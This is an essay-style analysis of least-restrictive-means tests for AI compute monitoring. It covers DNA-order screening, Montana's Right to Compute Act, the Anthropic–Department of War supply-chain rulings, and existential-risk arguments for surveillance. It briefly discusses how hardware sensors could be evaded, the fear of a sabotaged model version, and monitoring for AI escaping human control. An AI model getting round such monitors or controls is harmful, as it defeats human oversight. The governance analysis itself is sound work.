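Someone who wants to build a virus needs materials as well as advice. Some laboratories make DNA to order, and Shevlane describes their screening of orders as an older form of structured access. If a supplier refuses to make the DNA of a dangerous virus, the refusal has the same effect whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

Screening also raises a privacy problem, since a company's orders can reveal what drug it is developing. The list of dangerous sequences is sensitive too, because it could help someone choose a weapon. SecureDNA, a free screening service, protects both. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and encrypts each one before sending it. SecureDNA's servers process the pieces with a secret key, so that the system can compare them with dangerous sequences processed the same way.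 This keeps the order unreadable to the servers and the list hidden from the supplier.

Screening DNA orders mostly burdens DNA suppliers and the laboratories that buy from them. A vaccine researcher would still need to prove they had a good reason to order a dangerous sequence, but only a few specialists would need such vetting. Screening doesn't require reading anyone's conversations with an AI model, so it can completely replace monitoring for this step towards a weapon.

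A determined attacker could get around DNA screening by finding a supplier that doesn't screen, collecting a germ from nature, or buying a machine that prints DNA. Shevlane mentions proposals to build locks into those machines. Screening also doesn't help against hacking, which takes little more than a computer and an internet connection. Vetting and filters therefore matter more for cyberattacks than for biological ones.

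Where screening works, it weakens the case for reading conversations. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts to make a dangerous virus, screening alone would stop 80 and reading every chatbot conversation alone would stop 60. If the two measures work independently, reading would stop only 12 of the 20 attempts that get past screening. McMahan's method takes the milder measure as given, so a government would have to justify reading everyone's conversations by those 12 attempts rather than all 60. The number may be even lower, because people skilled enough to avoid screening are probably among the least likely to ask a chatbot for help.

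## Who must show that no less intrusive measure would do

Officials rarely have figures as neat as those for the imagined virus attempts. Milder measures are easy to imagine but hard to test, so the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose a law requires the least intrusive check that catches at least 95% of forbidden training runs. The state wants to send inspectors, and a company proposes electrical sensors instead. In the only trial so far, the sensors caught 19 of 20 disguised runs. Sensors that catch 99% of runs on average would miss at least one of 20 runs about 18% of the time, and sensors that catch only 85% would catch 19 or more about as often. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the sensors meet the 95% standard. The state may send its inspectors if the company must prove that the sensors meet it, but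 not if the state must prove that they don't.

A bigger trial would help. If the sensors caught all of 59 disguised runs, the state could be about 95% confident that the sensors met the threshold. But trials cost money, and the state has little reason to pay for one if it wins whenever the question stays open.

American judges uphold most economic regulation if they can think of any reason a legislature might have had for it, an approach called rational basis review. Appleseed AI's newsletter article *The Right to Compute* argues that this discourages legislators from gathering evidence, because evidence would only invite judges to look more closely. Under strict scrutiny, by contrast, the government has to prove that milder measures would not work. The law on online pornography stayed blocked in 2004 largely because the government had not yet shown that filters were less effective.

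For AI monitoring, the government should usually bear the burden of proof, because it is proposing the intrusion and can order trials in data centres, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot. But an AI company sometimes has the only relevant evidence. If it argues that its filter makes inspectors unnecessary, it should let officials test the filter. Challengers should also have to name a specific alternative before the government has to respond to it, so that judges don't strike down a rule because of a measure nobody has described.

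### Montana's right to compute

In 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). MultiState was tracking 986 AI bills across the 50 states that year and described the right to compute as a small movement against the trend towards regulation.

Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Legislators based the right on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression.

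The act's definitions are broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, networks, sensors and algorithms, whether digital or analogue. A government action can be a law, a permit, a test, a condition or an administrative practice. But the act applies only to the state and its local bodies, such as counties and cities. It would not stop Congress from requiring monitoring devices in every Montana data centre, and it does not limit the conditions that AI companies set for their customers.

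Under the act, an interest in protecting the public is compelling only if it is extremely important and "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". Judges normally ask separately how important the goal is and whether a milder measure would achieve it, but this definition combines the two questions. Taken literally, preventing a dangerous training run could be a compelling interest while inspection was the only way to do it, then stop being one once a good sensor could do the same job. The restriction would also fail if judges asked the two questions separately, so the odd wording often makes no difference.

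It could matter for the four interests that the act lists as examples:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system has a risk management policy;
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or ending nuisances from data centre buildings, which might include noise.

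If these interests are compelling by definition, legislators have declared in advance that nothing milder would achieve them, without giving any evidence. A judge could instead read the list as covering only cases where milder measures would fail. The first item, a written policy, is also a measure rather than a goal. The goal is presumably to keep power stations and similar facilities safe, and a policy is only one way to pursue it. The bill's title mentions both "shutdown capabilities" and a risk management policy, which suggests that legislators replaced a duty to be able to shut these systems down with a duty to write a policy. The new duty is clearly less intrusive, but the act doesn't explain why it would protect people well enough.

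### Applying the act to a monitoring rule

Suppose a Montana agency wanted to catch unlicensed training runs and ordered everyone with more than 1,000 AI chips to attach devices that record each workload. The agency might first argue that the act doesn't apply, because a recording device doesn't stop anyone from using a chip. That argument might work for a sensor that clamps around a cable. It is less convincing if owners are not allowed to switch on their chips without the device, since the act also covers conditions and permits.

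The agency would then need a compelling interest. The list of such interests does not include dangerous training, but it is not exhaustive. Legislators also acknowledged in the preamble that technology leaders fear some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety.

The agency would probably find it hardest to show that no alternative would do. Electrical sensors, network taps and repeated samples of work could all reveal less than a full record of workloads, so the agency would need evidence that they would miss too many forbidden runs. It would also have to show that its own devices would achieve something. If a company could avoid the rule by putting its chips in Wyoming, the rule might only move the dangerous training there, and it would be hard to call such a rule necessary.

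Legislators did not specify who must prove necessity or how effective a milder measure has to be. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the government has the burden of proof, as it does under similar wording in the Canadian Charter. But a judge could still require the milder measure to be equally effective or accept a small loss of effectiveness.

Appleseed AI welcomes the act because legislators would have to identify a compelling goal and show that they had considered other ways to reach it. The article argues that AI systems are now tools for speech, research and small business, so a law that limits who may use them is more than a minor economic regulation. It urges other states to follow Montana.

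The strongest argument against the act is that it applies the same demanding test to trivial and severe restrictions. A school that bans phones in lessons is a local body restricting pupils' use of their own computers. The ban hardly serves an interest of the highest order, yet most people would think it reasonable. Judges would probably uphold it, perhaps by interpreting the test so loosely that it would also give less protection to a newspaper whose servers the state wanted to monitor. A better law would reserve the full test for serious intrusions.

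Another problem is that new dangers come with little evidence, so a county that had to prove every milder measure would fail might lose a good rule as easily as a bad one. The act may also constrain agencies and cities more than the legislators whom Appleseed AI wants to discipline, because a later legislature can normally make an exception to an ordinary statute unless judges agree that the state constitution contains the right.

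### A finding without reasons

A federal law on military suppliers, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is more specific about the evidence officials must provide. It lets the Secretary of War exclude a company as a "supply chain risk" from supplying sensitive information systems. He must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why he rejected them. "Reasonably available" is easier to satisfy than Montana's "cannot be achieved", but Montana's law imposes no equivalent duty to explain the choice.

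The law became important in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

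Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin decided most of the case in its favour on 27 August. Lin held in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Hegseth had not made the determination the law required. He had written several times that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nobody in the department had recorded what those measures were or why they would fail. Lin inferred that he had merely repeated the words of the statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later declared that the department had considered less restrictive means, but this did not help because he gave no details. Hegseth had also sent six identical notices to congressional committees without discussing any alternatives.

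Lin then considered an obvious alternative, which was for the department to use its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying Claude. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The government replied that this would not keep Claude out of Anthropic's work as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this concern in the four-page memorandum justifying the designation. Ordinary rules also seemed to address it, since contractors generally may not give a subcontract worth more than $45,000 to a company that the government has debarred (formally barred from its contracts). Lawfare mentions a milder option, telling the main contractors on specific contracts not to use Anthropic.

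Under this law, the department had to give its reasons for rejecting these options, and Lin could not assume that it had any. It might have had good reasons, since the rule on subcontracts has an exception for off-the-shelf products that might cover some uses of Claude, and debarment is a severe step.

The department also failed to explain why it could not rely on testing. By the time of the ruling, it said it feared that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version of Claude. The department and its cloud providers already tested each version before approving it for use. Testing might not have been enough, since it can miss a hidden flaw. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so testing would have the same weakness with every supplier.

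Finally, the government argued that any procedural errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin disagreed because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind. This is a good reason to require officials to compare measures before they act. The requirement would be pointless if judges assumed that officials would have ignored the comparison.

The ruling is only an indirect precedent for AI safety measures. It concerned the exclusion of a supplier, not a safety rule, and the missing comparison with milder measures was one of several grounds. Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Many safety laws do not require a written finding about milder measures, so a judge could not simply apply the same reasoning to them. Legislators who want such a finding would have to require it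 in the law.

### The other designation

The department had also excluded Anthropic under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review such an exclusion. It upheld this one by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority.

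The judges were applying a different definition. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by "an adversary", but the majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who manipulates a product, whatever their motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required deception or subversion, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

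The majority was more lenient about alternatives. Bot Mutiny quotes it as accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. It is reasonable not to require so large an investigation, but officials could have compared total exclusion with a few general options, such as stricter tests or a ban limited to the most sensitive systems. If the burden of examining every case excused officials from making even that comparison, the duty to consider alternatives would disappear for the largest programmes, which usually affect the most people.

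The department's two designations also differed in how intrusive they were. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) explains that the broader law might prevent a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military system. The government had conceded that the narrower designation would not. The narrower designation was therefore a milder alternative, and an adequate record would explain why it was not enough.

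Neither dispute is necessarily over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court, which had not yet decided, would probably agree. The broader exclusion remains in force in the meantime. In the California case, an appeal against Lin's preliminary order of March reached the Ninth Circuit in April, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026).

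### What an adequate record would contain

To justify an AI safety measure, an agency could begin its record with a measurable goal, such as catching 95% of unlicensed training runs above a certain size. It would then list the serious options, including its existing powers and any alternatives that companies or the public have proposed. For each option, it would describe what the monitors would learn, who had tested the measure, and how hard they had tried to defeat it.

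The reasons for rejecting an option should be specific enough for somebody to check. "Sensors are inadequate" is no better than Hegseth's sentence. "In our trial, sensors missed 9 of 60 disguised runs, and sensors with network taps still missed 6" is specific enough, because outsiders could repeat the trial or suggest a better combination.

For the imagined rule in Montana, a first draft might look like this:

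| Option | Evidence | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from owners | Without outside checks, an owner can leave out a forbidden run | Not enough alone |
| Electrical sensors | Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 disguised episodes on one chip, but faced no opponent who could adapt | Test on many chips before rejecting |
| Network taps and repeated samples | Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of chips | Wait for results or run a trial |
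| Recording devices on every chip | The agency has not yet compared them with sensors | Not yet justified |

This draft would support a trial of the sensors, perhaps with independent engineers trying to defeat them, rather than the agency's rule. If the sensors failed, the agency would have much better evidence for its devices. Preparing the record is worthwhile partly because it can change the agency's mind.

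The agency should also be able to show that it made the comparison before it decided. Michael's memorandum was dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Lin took this as a sign that officials had written it to justify a decision Hegseth had already made. Regulations also assigned the risk assessment to the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. An AI agency could avoid a similar conflict of interest by asking a laboratory with no stake in the rule to test the alternatives.

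An agency's behaviour can also undermine the reasons it gives. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a security risk, Michael told the company the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a new contract. If a state called recording devices indispensable but exempted its own universities' chips, a judge would have reason to doubt that milder measures were inadequate.

Officials should be judged on the evidence that was reasonably available to them, as in Lazar's account of self-defence, so the record doesn't have to prove that no better measure could ever exist. Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, so the record should include a date for repeating the comparison.

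### Secrecy and speed

Officials may object that a detailed record would help people evade the rule. If an agency announced that its sensors could not detect training mixed with a weather simulation, people would use weather simulations to hide their training. That is a good reason to keep some test results confidential, but not to leave them unrecorded. Section 3252 already requires an explanation to congressional committees without requiring every detail to be published. An AI agency could publish the list of options and its general conclusions, and show the sensitive results only to legislators, a judge and a few outside experts.

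In Anthropic's case, the government pointed out that the law allowed it to limit disclosure. Lin replied that the government had given no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from notifying the company. It had even filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

Keeping evidence confidential still prevents the people being monitored from correcting it. An engineer might know how to fix the sensor's weakness with weather simulations but never learn of the problem. Officials should therefore withhold only the details that would help someone cheat, and let independent engineers examine those details.

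A more serious objection is that a danger may arrive before the comparison is finished. But the department had negotiated with Anthropic for months and allowed itself up to six more to remove Claude. Writing a few pages on the main alternatives would hardly have delayed the department. Lin found no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. Her preliminary order had blocked the designation for more than five months, and the government had not shown that this caused any harm.

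The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to urgency. When it refused to suspend the broader exclusion in April, it contrasted the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judicial interference in military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the department could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards because it needed to act quickly. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic complains that Hegseth had asserted urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

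Judges have good reason to be cautious about choosing an army's software during a war. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, suggests that judges defer to the government on how it uses a tool such as Claude within military systems, but examine more closely any penalties that put pressure on third parties. Compulsory monitoring of private data centres is more like those penalties, because it burdens companies and customers who may have no connection with the military. Judges should therefore expect the government to justify it more fully.

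How much evidence officials can give about the alternatives depends on how much time they have. In a month they could run a small trial, while in a day they could ask engineers about the obvious alternatives and write a page on each. Companies that dislike a rule can always suggest another study, so judges should ask whether officials seriously considered the main options in the time available, rather than whether they answered every possible question.

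## Whether existential stakes cancel the duty

Some people think that officials have no duty to look for milder measures if a mistake could kill everyone. They can argue for this from three premises:

1. **Danger:** a failure to control AI could end humanity.
2. **Priority:** any reduction in the chance of that outweighs any intrusion on privacy or liberty.
3. **Effectiveness:** the more intrusive measure reduces the chance further than the milder one does.

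If all three are true, a government should choose the more intrusive measure even if it reduces the danger only slightly more and the intrusion is severe. The priority premise separates this argument from an ordinary appeal to public safety. Someone who thinks only that a large reduction in danger can justify a large intrusion still has to compare the two.

Several people have made arguments close to this one, though few would state the priority premise so bluntly. The best known is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that only constant surveillance of everyone would prevent it. Bostrom offers this as one reason to strengthen surveillance and leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. A reply, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, grants that the claim is limited but still disputes it.

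In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) finds a similar argument hard to answer, although he is a libertarian. He expects that as technology gets cheaper and more powerful, one person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and that somebody among eight billion people will want to. Governments could restrict dangerous technologies or build defences, but Huemer doubts that anyone can foresee every threat. He suggests that everyone, including officials, might have to be under constant surveillance, and asks his readers for a better idea.

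*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a 2023 post, applies similar reasoning to AI. One company's safe AI does not stop another company from building a dangerous one, so the post concludes that safety depends on regulation that can stop everyone from doing so.

The danger premise is open to dispute. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) replies to Bostrom that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and concludes that worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea. Her point about motives is less reassuring for AI than for biological weapons, because a company could cause a disaster by accident while trying to make money. Even if the danger is real, the other two premises are weaker.

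### An invented calculation

Full inspection, in the earlier example, catches 97% of forbidden training runs, and the privacy-preserving check catches 95%. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody attempts a forbidden run, and a 10% chance that an undetected run kills everyone. All of these numbers are invented. The annual chance of extinction is 0.00003 with full inspection and 0.00005 with the check. The difference is

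0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000. Among eight billion people, that comes to 160,000 expected deaths a year. An expected death is an average over everything that might happen. In 49,999 years out of 50,000, choosing inspection would make no difference to whether humanity survived, and in the remaining year it would save everyone.

This is a serious argument for inspection even if the priority premise is false. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, a one-in-50,000 chance of losing them amounts to an average loss of about seven hours of life per person. Inspection would be worthwhile if having officials read everyone's data for a year were less bad than losing seven hours of life. Many people would probably accept that exchange.

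But the calculation assumes that nothing can go wrong with the inspections. If they also create a one-in-50,000 chance each year of something as bad as extinction, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, the whole advantage of inspection disappears, even without counting the loss of privacy. That risk could come from a 1% chance each year that a government turns the inspectors against its opponents, and a one-in-500 chance that this leads to permanent dictatorship.

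Counting future generations makes extinction much worse but doesn't restore the advantage. Huemer supposes that humanity could last another million years, with a steady population of eight billion and lives of 80 years. Then 100 trillion more people would live, and a one-in-50,000 chance of saving them is worth two billion lives. But a permanent dictatorship would ruin the same 100 trillion lives, so if it is as bad as extinction, a one-in-50,000 chance of it still cancels the benefit. If it is only a tenth as bad, it would take a one-in-5,000 chance of dictatorship to cancel the benefit.

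Higher estimates of the danger from AI strengthen the case for inspection. If there were a 50% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance that an undetected run killed everyone, inspection would prevent 40 million more expected deaths a year than the check. The inspections would cancel this benefit only if they had at least a one-in-200 chance of causing something equally bad. People who believe such estimates have good reason to accept intrusions that would be excessive under the lower ones.

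### Rights as limits on weighing

The priority premise implies that no intrusion can be too severe. If locking up 100,000 AI engineers for life would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion, anyone who accepts the premise would have to support it, even though it would prevent only eight expected deaths among people now alive.

Many philosophers would object that rights limit what people may do for the sake of better results. Deontology is a family of moral theories that count some acts as wrong even when they do more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the standard example of a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do this.

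Reading people's data may not be wrong for the same reason. One explanation of the surgeon case is that people have a right not to be used as a mere means to benefit others. The surgeon needs the healthy patient's body, but an inspector looking for forbidden training does not need an innocent customer's files. If that customer had never bought any computing power, the inspector would catch as many forbidden runs. The customer is more like someone on a side track when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five others. Most people think diverting the trolley is permissible.

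A right to privacy is therefore a better basis for the objection than a right not to be used. But few people think privacy is absolute, since they accept that police with a warrant may search a suspect's home. An absolutist could follow Immanuel Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". But it is hard to believe that we must not torture someone even to save the world, and much harder to believe that an official must not read an email even to save it.

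### Threshold deontology

Threshold deontology is an attempt to avoid both extremes. In the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, certain acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless the harm they would prevent is terrible enough. It might be permissible to torture an innocent person to save a thousand others, but not to save two. On this view, the danger of extinction could justify an intrusion that an ordinary danger could not.

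The threshold can be the same for every wrong, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that stepping on a baby would take a far greater danger to justify than stepping on a snail. A rising threshold seems more suitable for AI. A modest danger could justify counting a company's chips, but locking up its engineers would require a much greater one.

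Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), objects that any particular threshold in Moore's view looks arbitrary. If a thousand lives are enough to justify torture, it is hard to say why 900 are not. Alexander also describes an odd result just below the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, someone could make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save them by putting one more person in danger.

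An agency that wanted to inspect data centres could do something similar on paper. Suppose the law permits full inspection only if it would prevent at least 200,000 more expected deaths a year than the check would. In the invented example, the figure is 160,000. If the agency raised its estimate of the chance of a forbidden run from 1% to 1.25%, the figure would reach 200,000. Nobody could show the new estimate was wrong, and the change would remove a protection from everyone whose data passes through a data centre.

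In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore answers the charge that thresholds are arbitrary by arguing that when obligations conflict, the most stringent one prevails. On this account, a threshold is the point where the duty to prevent a disaster becomes more stringent than the duty not to harm someone. This explains why thresholds exist but does not help officials find one. Cook, in a 2017 master's thesis, proposes setting them democratically, based on people's common moral intuitions.

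Democracies already set precise cutoffs on continuous scales, such as speed limits and voting ages, so Cook's proposal is reasonable for laws about monitoring. It works less well for tiny probabilities, because people have poor intuitions about them. Huemer points out that most people would laugh at someone who worried about a one-in-a-million risk of anything, including extinction. A legislature could set the threshold after hearing from experts and have someone other than the inspecting agency estimate the danger.

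Another difficulty is that the usual examples involve certain disaster. In the torture case, a hidden nuclear bomb will go off unless somebody finds it, whereas choosing full inspection over the check would affect human survival in one year out of 50,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists have only recently begun to ask how to apply moral limits under uncertainty. One could apply the threshold to expected deaths, or insist on good evidence that a disaster is likely. Inspection is much easier to justify under the first option.

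Even when a danger is far above the threshold, officials have to choose between ways of preventing it. Suppose the police could find a bomb either by torturing one person or by asking another, and are sure that both would work. The number of lives at stake might make torture permissible if it were the only way, but here it would still be wrong. It would also be wrong for a government to read everybody's messages if it could prevent a catastrophe with sensors instead.

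### Very small chances of enormous losses

Huemer's figures also show how easily the priority premise could justify almost anything. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 100 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-trillion chance still amounts to 100. An official could justify putting cameras in every kitchen just by claiming a one-in-a-trillion chance that the cameras would stop someone from causing extinction.

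A critic could reply that the cameras have a one-in-a-trillion chance of provoking somebody into destroying it. Nobody has evidence about which chance is larger, so the calculation gives no reason to install the cameras or leave them out. The priority premise can guide a decision only when officials at least know whether a measure makes extinction more or less likely.

One possible solution is to ignore any chance below some limit, say one in 10,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes several problems with excluding possibilities from a calculation. One is that it makes people indifferent between a small risk of something bad and an equal risk of something much worse. A government with a limit of one in 10,000 would care no more about a one-in-50,000 chance of extinction than about the same chance of a train crash. It might also ignore fifty separate dangers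 of that size, although their combined risk is about one in 1,000.

It seems better to keep small chances in the calculation but ask where the numbers came from. Officials could learn from trials whether inspectors catch 97% or 95% of forbidden runs, but not whether an undetected run has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If informed people put that chance anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, inspection prevents between 1,600 and 800,000 expected deaths a year, and an agency should report the whole range.

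The value of the future may also be smaller than Huemer assumes. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that slightly reducing extinction risk has astronomical value (discussed in Harris 2023, *Summary: High risk, low reward*). He argues that if extinction risk is high in every century, surviving this one gains less than it seems to, because extinction will probably follow before long.

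With a 20% risk of extinction in each century, humanity would last about five more centuries on average. About 10 billion people would live in each, or 50 billion in total. A one-in-50,000 reduction in risk would then be worth about a million future lives, compared with two billion on Huemer's assumptions. Humanity would last a million years on average only if the risk were about one in 10,000 per century.

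The risk might fall that far if AI were the last great danger and humanity survived it. Someone who believes this can consistently place great value on small reductions in risk now. But people who expect new inventions to keep threatening humanity for thousands of years, as Huemer's argument about technology suggests, can't also expect 100 trillion future lives unless something reduces the danger.

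### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society's basic principles by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their position in it or which generation they belonged to. Rawls thought they would insist on certain equal liberties, including an equal right to vote.

Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that people choosing in this way would care greatly about extinction and so have a reason not to require democracy. Voters are often ill-informed or irrational, and elected politicians favour policies that bring visible benefits before the next election. A system that gave experts more influence, or chose legislators by lot, might deal better with a complicated, distant danger. Porter and Gibbons would let societies experiment with such systems.

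Their conclusion is much weaker than the priority premise. They argue that the danger of extinction gives people a significant reason to drop the requirement of democracy, but say that other reasons might outweigh this one. They keep Rawls's other protections, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and rule out arbitrary or autocratic government. Anyone who received less political power would also have to benefit from the arrangement. They allow that similar arguments might justify dropping other protections that hindered efforts to prevent extinction, but they don't make that case.

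They compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. A gambler has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even without having seen the other horses. But a gambler who backs the wrong horse can bet differently the next day, while citizens who give up their votes may not get them back from the new rulers. Monitoring may be just as hard to reverse, so an experiment with giving up votes or with monitoring should have a fixed end that the people in charge cannot postpone.

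Porter and Gibbons count permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. Without knowing who they would be, people would therefore want to reduce the total chance of either. One of them might be a dissident whose messages an inspector reads, and another might belong to a generation that never exists if the inspectors miss something. They would probably accept some intrusion for greater safety, but they would have no reason to accept a more intrusive measure that left the total chance the same.

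### Dangers that intrusive measures create

The effectiveness premise is true only if the more intrusive measure reduces the total danger. A higher detection rate does not establish this, because inspection can create new dangers and change how many people try to avoid being inspected.

Concentrated power is the most serious of these dangers. thedavidsj, the former government adviser, fears that severe controls on AI chips could lead to permanent authoritarian rule, especially when democratic institutions are already weakening. The adviser thinks this risk is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent, but this is a personal judgement, not a calculation. In the same post, thedavidsj accepts milder measures, including some export controls and checks on who buys computing power.

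AI makes such a regime easier to run. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has greatly reduced the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and countries with no history of authoritarian rule also buy the technology. A government that once needed thousands of people to read citizens' messages may now need only a few engineers, which would leave fewer people able to refuse an improper order.

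Bostrom accepts that building a surveillance system, even one kept on standby, risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests using structured transparency to limit what officials see, and requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate. He adds that a careful system might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a government from building a cruder one in a panic. These proposals are compatible with the least restrictive means test because they favor a less intrusive way of achieving the same protection.

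An undetected training run could also threaten liberty, because whoever controlled a very powerful AI might use it to seize power. Officials therefore have to estimate how each measure changes the chance of both extinction and dictatorship.

Intrusive measures may also deter states from joining an agreement. In Bostrom's example of a germ that could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens on privacy grounds would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. Other states would have good reason to complain but might not be able to make it comply. If inspectors catch 97% of forbidden runs in countries that join and none elsewhere, refusals by countries with 2.1% of all attempts would reduce overall detection to 95%, and refusals by countries with 10% would reduce it to 87%. Detection could be even lower, because a company planning a forbidden run would have a reason to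 move to a country that refused.

Weak verification can also deter states from joining. Keep the Future Human, which supports an international agreement not to build superintelligence, argues that countries need strong verification and enforcement to be confident that their rivals are complying. A government that distrusts its rival might reject the privacy-preserving check and sign only if its own inspectors could look inside the rival's data centres. Neither the mildest nor the strictest measures will necessarily attract the most members, so negotiators would have to find out which ones the important countries would accept.

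Companies that cannot leave the country may hide their work instead. *What are the limitations of compute governance?* warns that stricter controls could encourage people to create an entirely new supply chain for chips, or to find algorithms that need less computing. Inspectors who read trade secrets would give even law-abiding companies a motive to hide. At present, a secret data centre is good evidence that its owner is breaking the rules. It would be weaker evidence if many owners hid their data centres only to protect their designs from competitors.

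Inspectors would also collect data worth stealing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) supports an international body to watch for signs that AI systems are escaping human control, but warns that it would become a valuable target for "human and non-human actors". The danger is greater if inspectors can copy model weights. Suppose 1,000 inspectors have access to a powerful model, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of leaking it. The chance of a leak is then about 1% a year. If a leaked model had a 0.2% chance of killing everyone, a fiftieth of the danger from an undetected forbidden run, leaks would cancel the whole advantage of inspection.

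Milder measures can create similar problems, so only the additional danger from the more intrusive measure counts against it. That additional danger may still be large, because a thief has little use for a record showing that a chip raised no alarms last year, and a dictator could not use it to find dissidents.

### When a mild measure might fail completely

Defenders of intrusive measures can reply that a mild check might not work at all. A check that seems to catch 95% of forbidden runs in laboratory trials could fail every time against a hostile government that discovers a trick to defeat it. The 2023 post on AI regulation argues that people are safe only if nobody can ever build a dangerous, uncontrolled AI, so a single failure could be fatal.

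This argument is much better than the one from two percentage points. If there is a 20% chance that the check is useless and an 80% chance that it catches 95% of runs, its expected detection rate is 76%. On the invented numbers, full inspection, which catches 97%, would then prevent 1.68 million more expected deaths a year. About a one-in-4,800 chance of something equally bad would cancel that benefit, which is roughly ten times the chance needed before.

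But the reply gives officials a reason to test the check and combine it with others that would fail in different ways, not a reason to stop comparing measures. Full inspection can also fail completely, for instance if the forbidden run happens in a data centre the inspectors don't know about. A government that chose full inspection merely because it looked strict might be less safe than one that spent the same money on finding hidden chips.

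In the comments on the same post, one reader worried that enforcing a permanent ban would require a more stable society than any in history, and that its rulers could use their power to suppress dissidents or enrich themselves. The writer replied that people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression, and that some industries and researchers would simply have to give up certain projects. The reader could not think of an enforcement mechanism that could be used only for the ban.

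An electrical sensor on a chip's power cable can help reveal forbidden training but can't read anyone's messages. Whether a ban on such training threatens democracy therefore depends partly on how governments enforce it, so people who want a lasting ban have strong reason to find mild measures that work.

Not all the options have to involve monitoring, either. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports limits on AI capabilities, but argues that research on how to make AI safe is still well worth doing. Suppose that such research cut the chance that an undetected run would kill everyone from 10% to 5%. The annual risk with the mild check would fall to 0.000025, below the 0.00003 that full inspection achieves without the research. A government could pay for both the research and full inspection, but inspection would then prevent only 80,000 more expected deaths than the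 mild check, half as many as without the research. The research would help less if the people who break the law also ignored it.

### What the test still requires

Even people who accept the priority premise have to choose the milder of two equally effective measures. They believe reducing the danger of extinction outweighs any intrusion, but the more intrusive measure would not reduce that danger any further. Bostrom's wording also supports this. He imagines nuclear inspections "with whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary", and an intrusion is not necessary if a milder measure would protect people just as well.

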